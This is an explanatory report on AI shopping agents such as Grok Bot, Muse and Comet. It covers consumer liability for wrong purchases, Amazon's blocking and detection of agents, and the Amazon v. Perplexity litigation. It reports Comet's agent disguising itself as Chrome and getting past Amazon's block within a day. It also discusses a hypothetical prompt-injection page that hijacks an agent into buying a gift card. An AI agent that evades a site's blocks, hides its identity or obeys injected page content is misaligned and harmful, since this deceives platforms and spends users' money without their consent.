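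Ordinary contract law lets buyers cancel in fewer cases. If only the buyer was mistaken, the buyer can generally cancel only if the mistake was important. In addition, the seller must have caused the mistake or had reason to know of it, or enforcing the contract must be unconscionable. A shop that receives an order for 500 kettles from a private address might be expected to ask questions, but it has no reason to suspect that an order for a white lamp should have been for a black one.

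### Returns, cancellations and disputes

*The Next AI Frontier* (2025), from another US law firm, DWT, predicted that customers unhappy with an agent's choice will try to recover their money through returns or chargebacks. A return is usually easier because the customer doesn't have to prove that anyone made a mistake. But US federal law gives no general right to return something bought online, so customers depend on the shop's policy. They may have to pay postage or a restocking fee, and many shops refuse to take back opened software, food or personalised goods.

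For flights, the US Department of Transportation requires airlines to let customers either cancel without penalty within 24 hours of booking or hold a fare for 24 hours without paying. The rule applies to bookings made directly with the airline at least seven days before departure. Someone who checks the agent's confirmation email the same evening can usually fix a wrong date for free. After that, the airline owes a refund on a non-refundable ticket only if it cancels the flight or changes it significantly. Many airlines allow changes to standard tickets, but the passenger pays any difference in fare.

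A credit card customer can also report a billing error, which includes a charge for goods that the customer did not accept or that the shop did not deliver as agreed. The CFPB's *§ 1026.13 Billing error resolution* gives examples such as the wrong quantity, a different product or late delivery. If Grok Bot orders a black lamp and a white one arrives, the customer has a billing error. If the customer asked for black but Grok Bot ordered white, the customer does not have this kind of billing error, because the shop delivered what it agreed to supply.

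Goodwin thinks the words "not accepted" could cover more cases, and expects the merchant to bear the loss in practice. A customer might refuse the parcel or send it straight back, then argue that they never accepted the white lamp. State sales law partly supports this argument, because a buyer can reject goods even when doing so breaches the contract. However, the example of refused delivery in the CFPB's comments concerns goods that did not match the contract, so a bank could reasonably reject a claim over a lamp that did.

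The customer's written notice must reach the bank within 60 days after the bank sent the first statement showing the charge. The bank then has two full billing cycles, and no more than 90 days, to resolve the dispute. In the meantime, the customer does not have to pay the disputed amount, and the bank may not report it as overdue. A customer who pays through a wallet such as Link should keep these rights if the wallet charges the credit card for that exact purchase at the time of purchase.

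Regulation Z also lets customers raise a claim against a shop with the card issuer, but this adds little when the agent was at fault, because the customer needs a valid claim against the shop. The purchase must normally also exceed $50 and have taken place in the customer's home state or within 100 miles of their address. State law decides where an online purchase took place.

Debit card customers have fewer options. Consumer Compliance Outlook, a Federal Reserve publication, lists the errors that Regulation E covers. They include unauthorised and incorrect transfers but not wrong or unwanted goods. If the agent orders the wrong lamp but the bank transfers the right price to the shop, the payment contains no error.

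The card networks' own chargeback rules cover both types of card. The customer's bank reverses the payment, and the shop can contest this by sending evidence. The usual grounds are fraud, goods that never arrived, goods that did not match their description, and promised refunds that the shop did not pay. If a customer disputes a payment because of an agent's mistake, the shop can send the order and proof of delivery, which should normally defeat the claim.

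Better records would help establish who made the mistake. Google's Agent Payments Protocol can document what information each participant received, but it does not help when an agent buys something the user did not approve, according to Fortune's *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026). A detailed record could even hurt the customer's case by showing that the shop followed the agent's order correctly.

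Customers in the EU and the UK are much better off when an agent buys the wrong goods, because they can cancel most online purchases within 14 days without giving a reason. They may have to pay for return postage, and flights are excluded. Banks must refund unauthorised payments, and after a card theft a customer normally loses at most €50 in the EU or £35 in the UK. Unlike in the United States, a grossly negligent customer can lose that protection, and a bank might argue that uploading a card photo was grossly negligent. According to Chargeflow, which sells chargeback software, no law in force in the US, the EU or the UK as of November 2026 was written for purchases by agents. The company expects the EU's proposed Digital Fairness Act to be the first.

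### Which card companies cover agents' mistakes?

American Express is the only major card company known to have promised to cover losses from AI agents' purchases. It announced purchase protection for registered agents on 14 April (Fortune, 2026). An American Express executive told Digital Commerce 360 (2026) that the company would support both the customer and the merchant if the agent had made a mistake and they had not.

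The terms in American Express' *The next generation of commerce* apply to its US credit cards. The agent must be registered with the company and use its developer tools. It must also send American Express a customer-authenticated record of the purchase the customer wanted. If the agent then buys something else, the customer must first start a return where possible. American Express would cover the full price and other reasonable charges the mistake directly caused.

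American Express can refuse a claim if the request was subjective, such as a request for the "best" or a "really nice" item. Musk's request for the most fun Lego sets would probably fail on those grounds. A claim for a purchase made from a photo of a card would also fail if the agent just typed the card number into a shop's form, because American Express would have no record of what the customer wanted. There is also no evidence that Grok Bot was a registered agent.

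It is also unclear whether the cover has started. American Express's page says it will apply "in the future", but Kiplinger reported in November that the company was offering it. Customers would need to check with American Express before relying on it.

Visa's and Mastercard's programmes for agents mainly make payments safer. *X's AI tool Grok now allows users to buy or lend crypto* (Grigera Naón, 2026) describes how Visa's Intelligent Commerce gives an agent a token in place of the card number, and how Mastercard's Agent Pay lets verified agents buy within rules that the customer sets. A spending rule could stop an agent from paying too much for a flight but, like Link's limits, would not stop it from booking the wrong one. Neither network is known to refund that kind of mistake.

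### Four losses, with and without the pledge

The customers in these examples live in the United States and, unless the table says otherwise, pay with an ordinary credit card. The last column assumes SpaceX honours the pledge.

| What happens | Who pays under the default rules | What the pledge would add |
|---|---|---|
| Grok Bot books a $400 flight on the wrong date, and the customer notices three days later | The customer, who pays any fare difference for a new date or loses up to $400 if the ticket cannot be changed | The fare difference or the lost $400 |
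| Grok Bot pays $60 for the right kettle when another shop sells it for $45 | The customer, unless the shop accepts a return or matches the lower price | $15, if a poor price counts as a mistake |
| A thief spends $900 online with a card number that Grok Bot leaked | The bank, which can often pass the loss on to the shop. The customer owes nothing | Very little, except perhaps the cost of side effects |
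| A malicious web page makes Grok Bot buy a $300 gift card for an attacker | Unsettled. Probably the bank or the shop if the customer used a credit card, but more likely the customer with a debit card | Up to $300, if a hijacked purchase counts as a mistake |

The pledge would be worth most to the traveller, who has no good claim against the airline or the bank. The kettle buyer is in a similar legal position but has less to lose. An article on the legal site Mondaq predicts such disputes, in which the customer calls a more expensive purchase unauthorised while the bank and the shop consider it valid. The bank and the shop have the better argument because the shop charged the price it advertised.

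The law already protects cardholders from most of the loss, so Musk's promise to cover leaks is worth less than it sounds. It could still help debit card customers, because the thief takes money from their own accounts and the bank may investigate for up to ten business days before it has to return the money provisionally. If a rent payment fails in the meantime, SpaceX could cover the late fee.

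The malicious web page is the hardest case, because the customer gave the agent permission to shop but an attacker used prompt injection to choose the purchase. For credit cards, the CFPB's comments treat a transaction as unauthorised if someone obtained the card or "otherwise initiated the transaction" by fraud. That describes the attacker quite well, and the customer got no benefit from the gift card. The corresponding comment for debit cards mentions only a person who obtained the card or other means of access by fraud. An attacker who tricked the agent into paying never had the card, so a bank could argue that the customer's own agent made the payment.

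If the malicious page is a fake shop, the customer has a better claim, because the attacker obtained the card number by fraud and any later charges to the card are unauthorised. A credit card customer can also dispute the original payment, since the goods never arrived.

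## How and why did Amazon block Grok Bot?

On 15 October an X user posted a screenshot of a warning that appeared when Grok Bot tried to buy something on Amazon. According to the warning, continued access by an unauthorised AI agent breaches the Conditions of Use, the contract that Amazon's customers accept. The user's agent could then no longer open the site, according to *亚马逊，Agent最严厉的父亲* (2026), from the Chinese news portal ifeng (凤凰网). *Elon Musk, Amazon'a rakip bir girişim başlatma fikrini gündeme getirdi*, from the Turkish state news agency Anadolu Ajansı, gives nearly the same wording and describes the warning as what people see when they try to order through the agent.

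Amazon very likely did block Grok Bot. The warning came from Amazon's own site, more than one user complained, and Amazon had treated Meta's agent Muse in much the same way a month earlier. Still, no public statement by Amazon about Grok Bot has come to light, so it was reasonable for press reports to be cautious. *Elon Musk hints at launching Amazon competitor* (Mullick, 2026) called the restrictions "alleged", and 财联社 attributed the block to user feedback. Mullick's article went online at 18:25 UTC on 15 October, about twelve and a half hours after the pledge, and already covered Musk's reply, so he must have replied on 15 October UTC too.

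### What users lost, and for how long

The reports differ on how far the block went. Anadolu Ajansı and 财联社 report that Amazon stopped orders, while the user with the screenshot lost access to the whole site. Another user, whose Bot only handled Amazon returns, said in a post quoted by Anadolu Ajansı that they were watching the situation closely, which suggests that the Bot still worked then. Amazon may have blocked some accounts before others, or stopped purchases first and browsing later. 凤凰网 reports that Muse also had trouble with ordinary browsing after Amazon blocked its purchases.

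None of these reports mentions Amazon closing a customer's account. As far as is known, the customers could still log in and shop themselves.

It is also uncertain when the block began. A user had complained to Musk about Amazon on the weekend of the Lego order, so the block may already have been several days old when the 15 October screenshot was taken.

The block was probably still in place in early December. International Business Times' *Elon Musk Floats Amazon Rival After Grok Bots Get Blocked* (2026), published on 21 November, described the agents as blocked, and nobody has reported that Amazon let them back in. But the article is about a possible rival store, so it is weak evidence that anyone had tried to order again that week.

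### How a shop recognises an agent

It is unknown how Amazon identified Grok Bot. Shops generally combine several kinds of evidence.

The simplest method is for the agent to identify itself. Whenever a browser requests a page, it sends a line of text called a user agent string, which normally names the browser and the operating system. An agent can put its own name there, but any program can send the same text, so the string alone proves little. PPC Land's *Amazon forces shoppers into arbitration five years after dropping it* (2026) describes a stronger method called Web Bot Auth, promoted by the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare. The agent's operator signs each request with a secret key, and the website checks the signature against a published key. Other programs can't produce the signature without the secret key.

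Websites can also check a visitor's declared name by looking up the visitor's network address. Amazon tells publishers that its advertising crawler, AmazonAdBot, gives its name in the user agent string and that a lookup of its network address returns an Amazon domain. If a visitor uses that name but the lookup returns a different domain, the name is false.

A visitor's network address can help a website detect automated traffic even when the visitor doesn't identify itself. Cloud companies own known ranges of addresses, while most shoppers connect through a home broadband or mobile provider. Grok Bot's requests probably reach Amazon from a data centre, but so do requests from many people who use a company network or a VPN, a service that routes their traffic through another computer.

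A web page can also detect a computer's screen size, installed fonts, time zone and type of graphics hardware through the browser. A virtual machine in the cloud often has no physical screen or ordinary graphics card. If thousands of customers seem to have identical, unusual computers, the shop can guess that they are using the same service.

Behaviour can also help distinguish an agent from a person. An agent that works from screenshots waits for the model's output, makes one precise click and waits again, while people scroll past things, move the mouse without clicking and go back to compare prices.

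Once the customer has logged in, the shop can compare these signals with the account's history. If a customer has ordered from the same phone in Ohio for six years and the shop suddenly sees a connection from a data centre, with clicks at regular intervals, the customer is probably using an agent. The shop can then show a notice to that account alone.

Each clue is unreliable alone. In an invented example, 100 of 10,000 visits come from agents, and a test flags 90% of agents and 1% of people. It flags 90 agents and 99 people, so most of the flagged visitors are human. If the shop acts only when a second, independent test with the same accuracy also flags the visitor, it catches 81 agents and about one person. Real clues are less independent, because a customer who uses a VPN may also have a browser with unusual privacy settings.

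These errors may be one reason Amazon shows a warning first. A customer who sees it by mistake can dismiss it and continue, but one whose account Amazon closed by mistake would lose their order history and perhaps a Prime membership. The warning also makes it hard for customers who use an agent to claim later that they did not know the rule.

### Why robots.txt does little here

Websites have a much older way of turning programs away, a short public text file called robots.txt. It lists crawlers by name and the parts of the site they should not visit. Crawlers are programs that collect pages in bulk, for example for a search engine. A well-behaved crawler reads the file before it fetches anything else.

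The file is only a request, which crawlers can ignore, and it is not legally binding, according to EMARKETER's *Amazon moves to shut out ChatGPT bots as agentic shopping pressure rises*. It also identifies crawlers by name. Meta's Muse had no user agent to list, so Amazon relied on its Conditions of Use instead, according to Manic (2026) in *Amazon Blocked Meta's Muse, And Robots.txt Had Nothing To Say*.

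An agent logged in as a customer is even further from the crawlers that robots.txt was made for. It opens the shop in a browser, and browsers do not check the file, because a person who types in a web address is not crawling the site. To the shop, the visit looks like a customer checking a basket.

Amazon makes a similar distinction for its own software, and an agent maker could use the same argument to defend its product. In its guide for website owners, Amazon promises that its automated crawlers respect robots.txt. But it says Amzn-User, which fetches live pages to answer customers' questions, "may not follow all robots.txt directives" because a user can initiate its actions.

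### From crawlers to shopping agents

Amazon started by blocking crawlers. According to PPC Land's *Amazon blocks AI bots from major tech companies amid commerce battle*, it was among the large websites that blocked GPTBot within two weeks of OpenAI announcing it in August 2023. GPTBot collects text for training models and does not make purchases.

Two years later, the additions were more closely related to shopping. PYMNTS's *Amazon Updates Code to Keep Out Google AI Shopping Tools* reported that Amazon changed its code in July 2025 to keep out new Google agents. Modern Retail's *Amazon quietly blocks AI bots from Meta, Google, Huawei and more* (2025) reported that Amazon added six more crawlers the following month. In November it listed two more from OpenAI. One of them, ChatGPT-User, fetches a page when somebody asks ChatGPT a question, and the other serves OpenAI's search engine. Modern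 Retail's *Amazon quietly blocks more of OpenAI’s ChatGPT web crawlers* (2025) quoted an estimate by OpenAI's economists that these agents help answer around 50 million shopping queries a day.

| Date | Whose software | What Amazon did |
|---|---|---|
| August 2023 | OpenAI's training crawler | Listed it in robots.txt |
| July 2025 | Google's shopping agents | Changed the site's code to exclude them |
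| August 2025 | Crawlers from Meta, Google, Huawei, Mistral and others | Listed them in robots.txt |
| November 2025 | Two more OpenAI crawlers | Listed them in robots.txt |
| September 2026 | Meta's Muse | Asked Meta to remove Amazon from the agent, then blocked it |
| October 2026 | SpaceX's Grok Bot | Showed a warning that cited the Conditions of Use; at least one agent lost all access |

Also in November 2025, Amazon sued Perplexity, which makes the AI browser Comet. 财联社 wrote that Amazon had sued over Google's and OpenAI's assistants too, but this is probably a mistake, since other outlets describe only blocking. In late September 2026, TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026) reported that Amazon was working to block both companies' agents. This may refer to a stronger measure than robots.txt, where Amazon had already listed some of their software by name.

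Amazon therefore applied an existing policy to Grok Bot. SpaceX launched the agent in August, and Amazon seems to have begun enforcing its rules against it in October, around the time Musk was telling his followers to shop with it. His posts may have drawn Amazon's attention, but Amazon blocked Muse less than two weeks after that agent launched, without any such posts from Musk. It is unknown whether Amazon first asked SpaceX to keep Grok Bot off its site.

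### Amazon's rules for agents

Amazon's rules on agents are at least sixteen months older than the block. The 30 May version of its *Conditions of Use* (2025) has a section on agents, which it defines as software or services that take "autonomous or semi-autonomous action" for someone. *Agent Transparency and Access Requirements* (2026), from ConductAtlas, an archive of companies' terms, recorded the same requirements on 9 July 2026 and had found no equivalent clause at the other platforms it tracks. PPC Land confirmed that the section was also in the 14 August version.

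An agent must:

- identify itself in every request, by adding the word "Agent", a slash and its name to the user agent string
- answer truthfully when asked whether it is a person or a computer
- not imitate human typing or browsing, and not complete or get round CAPTCHAs
- not get round any measure that blocks or limits agents
- stay away altogether once Amazon has asked it to

Amazon can also limit any agent's access at its sole discretion, including by technical means, even if the agent meets every requirement. If Grok Bot identified itself as "Agent/GrokBot" in every request, Amazon could recognise it more easily and could still refuse it. It is not known whether Grok Bot does this.

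SpaceX's instruction that the Bot should pass CAPTCHAs to the user fits the rule that an agent must not solve them. But this does not make the agent acceptable to Amazon, because the agent still makes the purchase after the customer proves that a person is present by solving the CAPTCHA.

The contract binds customers even if SpaceX never agreed to it. The section applies to anyone who uses or allows an agent on Amazon, and customers accept responsibility for all activity under their accounts. Amazon reserves the right to cancel orders and close accounts, so someone who keeps sending a Bot after the warning could lose their account. Since August, a customer challenging such a decision would generally have to use small claims court or individual arbitration, a private alternative to a lawsuit.

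Since 4 March 2026, Amazon has applied similar rules to companies that sell through it. Their software must identify itself and stop when Amazon asks, according to PPC Land's *Amazon's new AI agent rules shake up sellers before March 4 deadline*. Amazon does let sellers use some agents to adjust prices and manage advertising.

### The reasons Amazon gave for blocking Muse

Amazon's statements about Muse, the assistant Meta launched in September, are the best available guide to why it blocked Grok Bot. Bishop (2026), in *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping*, reported on 20 September that Amazon had blocked Muse over security, privacy and transparency, after Meta refused its request to remove Amazon's site from the assistant entirely. Customers who tried to shop through Muse then saw a pop-up message that the agent was not authorised.

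The complaint about transparency was that Meta had not told Amazon in advance and that Muse did not identify itself while it browsed and bought, as The News International's *Can AI agents shop freely online?* (2026) also reported. A shop has legitimate uses for this information. For example, if an account suddenly orders ten tablets, the fraud team would want to know whether the order came from the customer, the customer's software or a thief.

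Amazon objected on security and privacy grounds that Muse appeared to collect and keep customers' login details. Meta replied that Muse cannot see passwords or payment details, which stay in protected storage. TechSpot thought the two accounts partly contradicted each other, but both could be accurate, because Meta can hide a password from its model and still hold it on its servers, where an intruder might find it.

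Amazon could make the same objection to Grok Bot with some justification, because all of a user's Bots share the same signed-in browser sessions. Amazon's customer service might have to deal with the results of a leak or wrong order on another company's machine.

The fourth reason, quality of service, comes mainly from earlier disputes. When Amazon told Perplexity to stop in November 2025, it argued that agents would make shopping worse for customers, according to SiliconANGLE's *Amazon blocks Perplexity from sending its AI agents to purchase goods* (2025). Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, complained around the same time that many shopping agents gave wrong prices, delivery dates and stock levels. Experiments with shopping agents support the general worry, and when an agent buys the wrong size, the shop has to process the return. This is an argument for excluding inaccurate agents, but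 Amazon's rules set no standard of accuracy that an agent could meet to be allowed in.

In a statement on Muse, Amazon spokesperson Lara Hendrickson said that apps that buy from other businesses for their users should "operate openly and respect service provider decisions about whether or not to participate." She compared them to food delivery apps, which work with restaurants, and online travel agencies, which work with airlines. Digital Watch's *Perplexity’s Comet hits Amazon’s policy wall* reported that Amazon had made the same comparison in its dispute with Perplexity.

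The comparison is only partly convincing. A delivery app publishes a restaurant's menu, takes orders from the public and sends its own couriers, so a mistake in the menu can harm the restaurant's reputation with many people at once. Grok Bot signs in to one customer's account and orders for that customer, more like an assistant who shops for an employer. But an assistant works for one household, while SpaceX can change how hundreds of thousands of people shop with a single update.

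### Advertising and the customer relationship

Critics think Amazon is mainly protecting its income. The company earned $68.6 billion from advertising in 2025, about a tenth of its revenue, and $19.8 billion in the second quarter of 2026, 26% more than a year earlier. Much of this money comes from sellers who pay for a prominent place in search results.

Amazon's advertising business depends on people looking at the page. Someone who asks Grok Bot for a phone charger may see only the finished order, so a seller has little reason to pay to advertise during that visit. The agent does see the advertisements, but they may make it slightly less likely to choose a product, as the "sponsored" label did in Allouah and colleagues' experiment. If agents handled a tenth of the shopping on Amazon and sellers stopped paying to advertise during those visits, Amazon would lose very roughly $7 billion a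 year in advertising revenue, though it would still earn money on the sales.

Amazon could also lose its position as the place where shoppers start. According to Modern Retail's article on the OpenAI crawlers, Amazon has almost 40% of US online spending, and 90% of its shoppers begin their search on its site. An agent that receives the request first can compare Amazon with other shops before Amazon knows the customer wants anything. Scot Wingo, the founder of a company that helps brands sell through agents, told Modern Retail that Amazon did not want to become "the back end of the internet".

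Finally, Amazon has its own shopping agents to promote. More than 300 million people used its assistant Rufus in 2025. In May 2026 Amazon replaced it with Alexa for Shopping, which answers some search-bar queries by default, according to Bloomberg's *Amazon Puts Alexa Inside the Shopping Search Bar in AI Push* (2026). The new assistant can also show sponsored products. Amazon has said that shoppers who use Rufus are 60% more likely to complete a purchase. However, shoppers who ask an assistant about particular products may already be closer to a decision than those who are only browsing, so this figure does not prove that Rufus persuades people to buy.

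Amazon says it objects to how these agents operate, not to agents as such. Jassy told investors in autumn 2025 that the company was talking to makers of shopping agents and expected to "find ways to partner" with them once the experience was good enough for customers. His remarks fit both Amazon's stated reasons and the critics' explanation, because an agreement could cover errors and security as well as money.

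Amazon's robots.txt file gives the critics some support. It excludes OpenAI's ChatGPT-User, Anthropic's Claude-User and Google's GoogleAgent-Shopping. Amazon can list these programs because their names are published, so a lack of transparency cannot be the whole reason for excluding them. Amazon can still object that they take part without its consent, and the consent requirement is the part of its policy that best protects its commercial interests.

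### Amazon's own agent in other shops

Amazon also sends an agent to other companies' websites. Since April 2025, its Buy for Me feature has let customers order products that Amazon does not sell. The customer confirms the address and payment method in Amazon's app, and Amazon's AI places the order on the other shop's website. That shop ships the goods and handles returns. By March 2026, Shop Direct, the catalogue behind the feature, listed more than 100 million products from over 400,000 merchants, and customers could buy tens of millions of them through Buy for Me.

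Some of these merchants had never agreed to take part. Bloomberg's *Amazon AI Tool Offers Merchants’ Products Without Their Consent* (2026) reported that Sarah Burzio, who sells stationery, noticed a flurry of orders around Christmas 2025 from unfamiliar email addresses ending in "buyforme.amazon". She was pleased to have the customers until people started to complain. Amazon's AI had generated the listings, which did not always match the products. According to 凤凰网's summary of the investigation, Amazon showed a larger version of a small stress ball sold by one stationery shop, and buyers asked the shop for refunds.

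Amazon replied that merchants can opt out at any time and that the feature helps independent shops reach more customers. The email addresses also made the orders traceable to Amazon, so Buy for Me was more open about its origin than Muse apparently was.

Amazon can defend both blocking Muse and sending its own agent to other shops if an agent only has to leave when a shop asks. It lets merchants opt out, and it blocked Muse after Meta refused to remove Amazon. But Amazon also criticised Meta for not telling it in advance, and by that standard it should have contacted Burzio before its own agent placed the first order. A small shop may also find it harder than Amazon does to notice such an agent and opt out.

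### Shops that admit agents

By contrast, Shopify, whose software runs online stores for other businesses, is opening its product catalogue to more agents. It announced the change on 13 October, two days before the screenshot of Amazon's warning, and was already working with Muse. Agents connect through Shop MCP, which uses a common standard for linking AI models to outside data and tools. A compatible agent can search more than a billion products, fill a basket and pay through Shopify's wallet, Shop Pay.

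A channel like this removes several of the problems Amazon complains about. The agent receives the price and stock level as data instead of a screenshot. Shopify also knows that it is dealing with an agent, because ordinary customers do not use this channel. However, the channel does not ensure that the agent picks the right product.

Shopify can be more welcoming to agents than Amazon because it charges merchants for software and payment processing, so it earns money on an order whether a person or an agent places it. It also has much less advertising revenue to lose. Its merchants might still lose some contact with their customers, who may not remember which shop the agent bought from.

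Large retailers have also experimented with selling through AI. In autumn 2025 Walmart agreed to sell its products inside ChatGPT through a feature called Instant Checkout, and Target announced its own app there. The results are hard to judge. Modern Retail reported that ChatGPT accounted for about 36% of Walmart's visits from links on other sites, but those made up less than 5% of all visits, so ChatGPT's share of the total was under 2%. By June 2026 OpenAI had scaled back Instant Checkout, according to Axios' *SpaceXAI and Gopuff help you shop for more stuff* (2026).

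Amazon has probably not lost many sales so far by blocking agents. It would lose more if more customers let an agent choose the shop. By November Grok Bot could pay with Shop Pay, so a user who only wanted a black desk lamp could let the agent order it from a Shopify store. The user whose Bot handled returns had no such alternative, because Amazon purchases can only be returned to Amazon.

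## Can Amazon lawfully keep a customer's agent out?

Amazon can show a warning or refuse a connection without going to court, but it needs a court's help when a company gets round the block and won't withdraw its agent. Amazon accuses Perplexity, the maker of the AI browser Comet, of doing this, and their lawsuit is the best guide to what could happen with Grok Bot. In August 2026 an appeals court found that Amazon probably could not use the main US anti-hacking law against Comet. But Amazon can still block agents and enforce its contract with customers, and the ruling may not protect an agent that runs in the cloud.

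### From a warning letter to an injunction

Comet runs on the user's computer and works much like Google Chrome. Its optional agent, the Assistant, takes screenshots of the page, sends them to Perplexity's servers and receives instructions on what to do next.

Perplexity had sent software to shop on Amazon before it released Comet. In 2024, its "Buy with Pro" feature placed customers' orders through a few Amazon accounts that Perplexity managed. Amazon objected, partly because customers could have trouble returning goods bought through someone else's account. Perplexity agreed to keep agents off the site until the two companies settled terms, according to *Demand to Cease and Desist* (Kaba, 2025), a letter Amazon's lawyer sent to Perplexity on 31 October 2025.

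Kaba wrote that in August 2025 Amazon detected Comet's agent disguised as an ordinary Chrome browser. Perplexity refused to identify the agent, so Amazon blocked it. Within 24 hours, a new version of Comet got through. Perplexity disputes that it knowingly changed the agent's identification after the block. Kaba gave the company until 5 p.m. on Monday 3 November to comply.

Amazon sued Perplexity the next day, arguing that trespass is no less unlawful when it "involves code rather than a lockpick" (Insurance Journal, 2025). Perplexity had already called Amazon's legal threat bullying.

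On 9 March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney, a federal district judge in Northern California, granted Amazon a preliminary injunction, an order that applies while a case continues. She barred Perplexity from using AI agents to access Amazon's protected systems or opening accounts for that purpose, and ordered it to destroy the Amazon data its agents had obtained, according to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026). The injunction never took effect, because Chesney suspended it for a week so that Perplexity could appeal, and on 17 March the appeals court put it on hold until the appeal ends, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026).

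### Whose permission counts?

Amazon relied on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), which Congress passed in the 1980s to punish hacking. A company can sue under it if someone intentionally accessed a computer without authorisation, obtained information from it and caused at least $5,000 of loss within a year. Amazon could show the loss fairly easily, because its employees had spent many hours building tools to detect and block Comet. The harder part of its case had three premises:

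1. Perplexity itself accesses Amazon's computers when the Assistant shops there.
2. A customer's permission does not settle the matter, because the computers belong to Amazon.
3. Once Amazon has expressly refused Perplexity, any further access is unauthorised.

Amazon had a strong precedent for the second and third premises in *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, a 2016 decision of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for nine western states. Power ran a website that combined people's contacts from several social networks. With its users' consent, it sent promotional messages to their friends through Facebook. Power continued after Facebook sent a cease-and-desist letter, and the court held it liable for what it did after the letter.

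The judges in that case compared Power to someone who borrows a friend's key to a safe deposit box and then turns up at the bank with a shotgun. The bank can throw out and ban the visitor even though the friend gave permission. Until Facebook objected, though, Power could reasonably have thought that its users' consent was enough. The court also held that breaking a website's terms of use does not by itself violate the CFAA. Under this precedent, Amazon could not have won on the agent clause in its Conditions of Use alone, but it might have won on its direct refusals to Perplexity.

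Chesney accepted this reasoning. In her short order, she found strong evidence that Comet entered accounts "with the Amazon user's permission but without authorization by Amazon". At the hearing, she had indicated that the decision was close.

PYMNTS's *Perplexity Asks Federal Court to Lift Amazon Shopping Agent Ban* reports Perplexity's objection that such a rule would let any platform shut out other companies' agents, whatever its users wanted. That is largely true, although platforms can often block agents by technical means anyway. Chesney's order would have added the threat of legal penalties for a company that kept finding ways in. Kieran McCarthy criticised the order for a different reason in *When Can Amazon Block an Agentic AI Service?*, calling it a "shockingly poor effort" to apply the CFAA to agents after *Van Buren*. In that 2021 case, the Supreme Court read the law narrowly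 and described access as entering a computer system.

### Why the appeals court reversed the order

The two companies disagreed most sharply over the first premise. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), Perplexity maintained that "the only relevant access to Amazon's servers was by users". It compared the Assistant to Apple's Safari browser, which can fill in a customer's address and card details at checkout without anyone thinking Apple has visited the shop.

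Amazon replied that Safari does not decide what to click. In December 2025, it had argued that even if Comet's agent works through the user's computer, the agent exists on Perplexity's system and does the sending and receiving, according to MLex's *Amazon files reply supporting injunction in US case against Perplexity AI* (2025). Perplexity had described the Assistant as behaving like an efficient human shopper, and Amazon cited this as an admission that the Assistant acts autonomously.

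At the Ninth Circuit's hearing of the appeal on 11 June, one judge worried about the "unintended consequences" of upholding the injunction, as Riley (2026) reported in *9th Circ. Fears Unknowns In Amazon's Fight With Perplexity AI*. All three judges sided with Perplexity on 4 August. It was the first ruling by a federal appeals court on AI agents and the CFAA, according to Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026).

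In *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc*, Judge Milan Smith (2026) began with the wording of the CFAA, which punishes "whoever" accesses a computer. "Whoever" means a person or a company. The Assistant is neither, so it cannot be the one that gains access. The judges then asked whether Perplexity gained access by using the Assistant as its tool.

They answered no because of how the data travels. When a customer opens an Amazon page in Comet, the browser on the customer's machine requests it from Amazon. The Assistant analyses what the browser displays and may send a screenshot to Perplexity, whose servers send back instructions but don't contact Amazon's servers directly. Smith concluded that the user accesses Amazon with the Assistant's help, and that receiving screenshots and sending instructions does not by itself count as entering Amazon's computers.

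Neither side's main precedent quite fitted the case. Amazon relied on *Power Ventures*, but the court there had assumed that Power accessed Facebook and focused on whether the access was authorised. Perplexity relied on *Meta v. BrandTotal*, where a browser extension copied data that Facebook had already sent to the user, but Smith acknowledged that the Assistant does more than collect data passively.

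The judges also invoked the rule of lenity, under which courts resolve real ambiguity in a criminal law in the defendant's favour. The CFAA is mainly a criminal law, and its words mean the same in a civil case. If Perplexity had broken the CFAA by shopping on Amazon, a customer who asked the Assistant for a phone charger might have committed a crime by helping. Smith doubted that Congress had wanted that.

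Amazon's evidence of harm did not persuade the court either. Amazon argued that the Assistant might not choose the best price or delivery method, but the judges questioned how much customers would blame Amazon for an agent they had chosen themselves. Amazon's security expert described only one risk that involved a shopping website, and that website was not Amazon's. Perplexity said that the expert could not fully reproduce the risks and that the company had since fixed any that existed.

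Amazon lost under California's computer access law for the same reason. That law defines access more broadly, to include causing a computer to process data. But it still applies to the person who causes the access, and the judges again held that that person was the user.

### What is still undecided

The August ruling concerned an injunction and did not decide the case. The judges found Amazon unlikely to win on the evidence so far and sent the case back to Chesney. They did not reach the second and third premises, so *Power Ventures* still applies to those. If another agent's maker does access Amazon's computers after Amazon has expressly refused, its customers' consent may not help it.

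Smith limited the ruling to the Assistant as the court papers described it. He did not decide whether Perplexity could be liable in tort, the law of civil wrongs, or whether a company might control an agent in a way that would count as entering Amazon's servers. Courts outside the Ninth Circuit, including those in Texas, where SpaceX is based, don't have to follow the ruling.

Amazon asked a larger group of the court's judges to rehear the appeal. It argued that the panel had applied the wrong standard of review and that the panel's ruling should not "occupy the field" when there was so little case law (Mealey's, *Amazon Asks Ninth Circuit For En Banc Review*, 2026). The court refused on 10 September (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026).

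Eleven days later Amazon filed an amended complaint based on contract law rather than hacking law. According to *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026), the complaint accuses Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that evidence from its own servers contradicted. The accusation would be most damaging if it concerned the claim that Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's. Smith said the court had not ruled on a "different record", and proof that the servers do contact Amazon's would give Amazon one.

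No lawsuit by Amazon against Google or OpenAI has come to light, although 财联社 reported that Amazon had sued both. 凤凰网 mentioned only a lawsuit against Perplexity in its report the same day.

### Suing, blocking and enforcing the contract

Because of Perplexity's victory in August, no court order currently keeps Comet off Amazon, but the ruling does not require Amazon to serve Comet. Amazon has several ways to act against an agent, and the ruling affects only some of them.

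| What Amazon can do | What it needs | Position after the August ruling |
|---|---|---|
| Sue the agent's maker under the CFAA | Proof that the maker itself accessed Amazon's computers without authorisation | Likely to fail against Comet on the evidence so far |
| Sue the maker in contract or tort | An agreement with the maker, or proof of a recognised civil wrong | Undecided |
| Block the agent technically | A way to recognise it | Unaffected |
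| Enforce the Conditions of Use against the customer | The customer's acceptance of those conditions | Unaffected |

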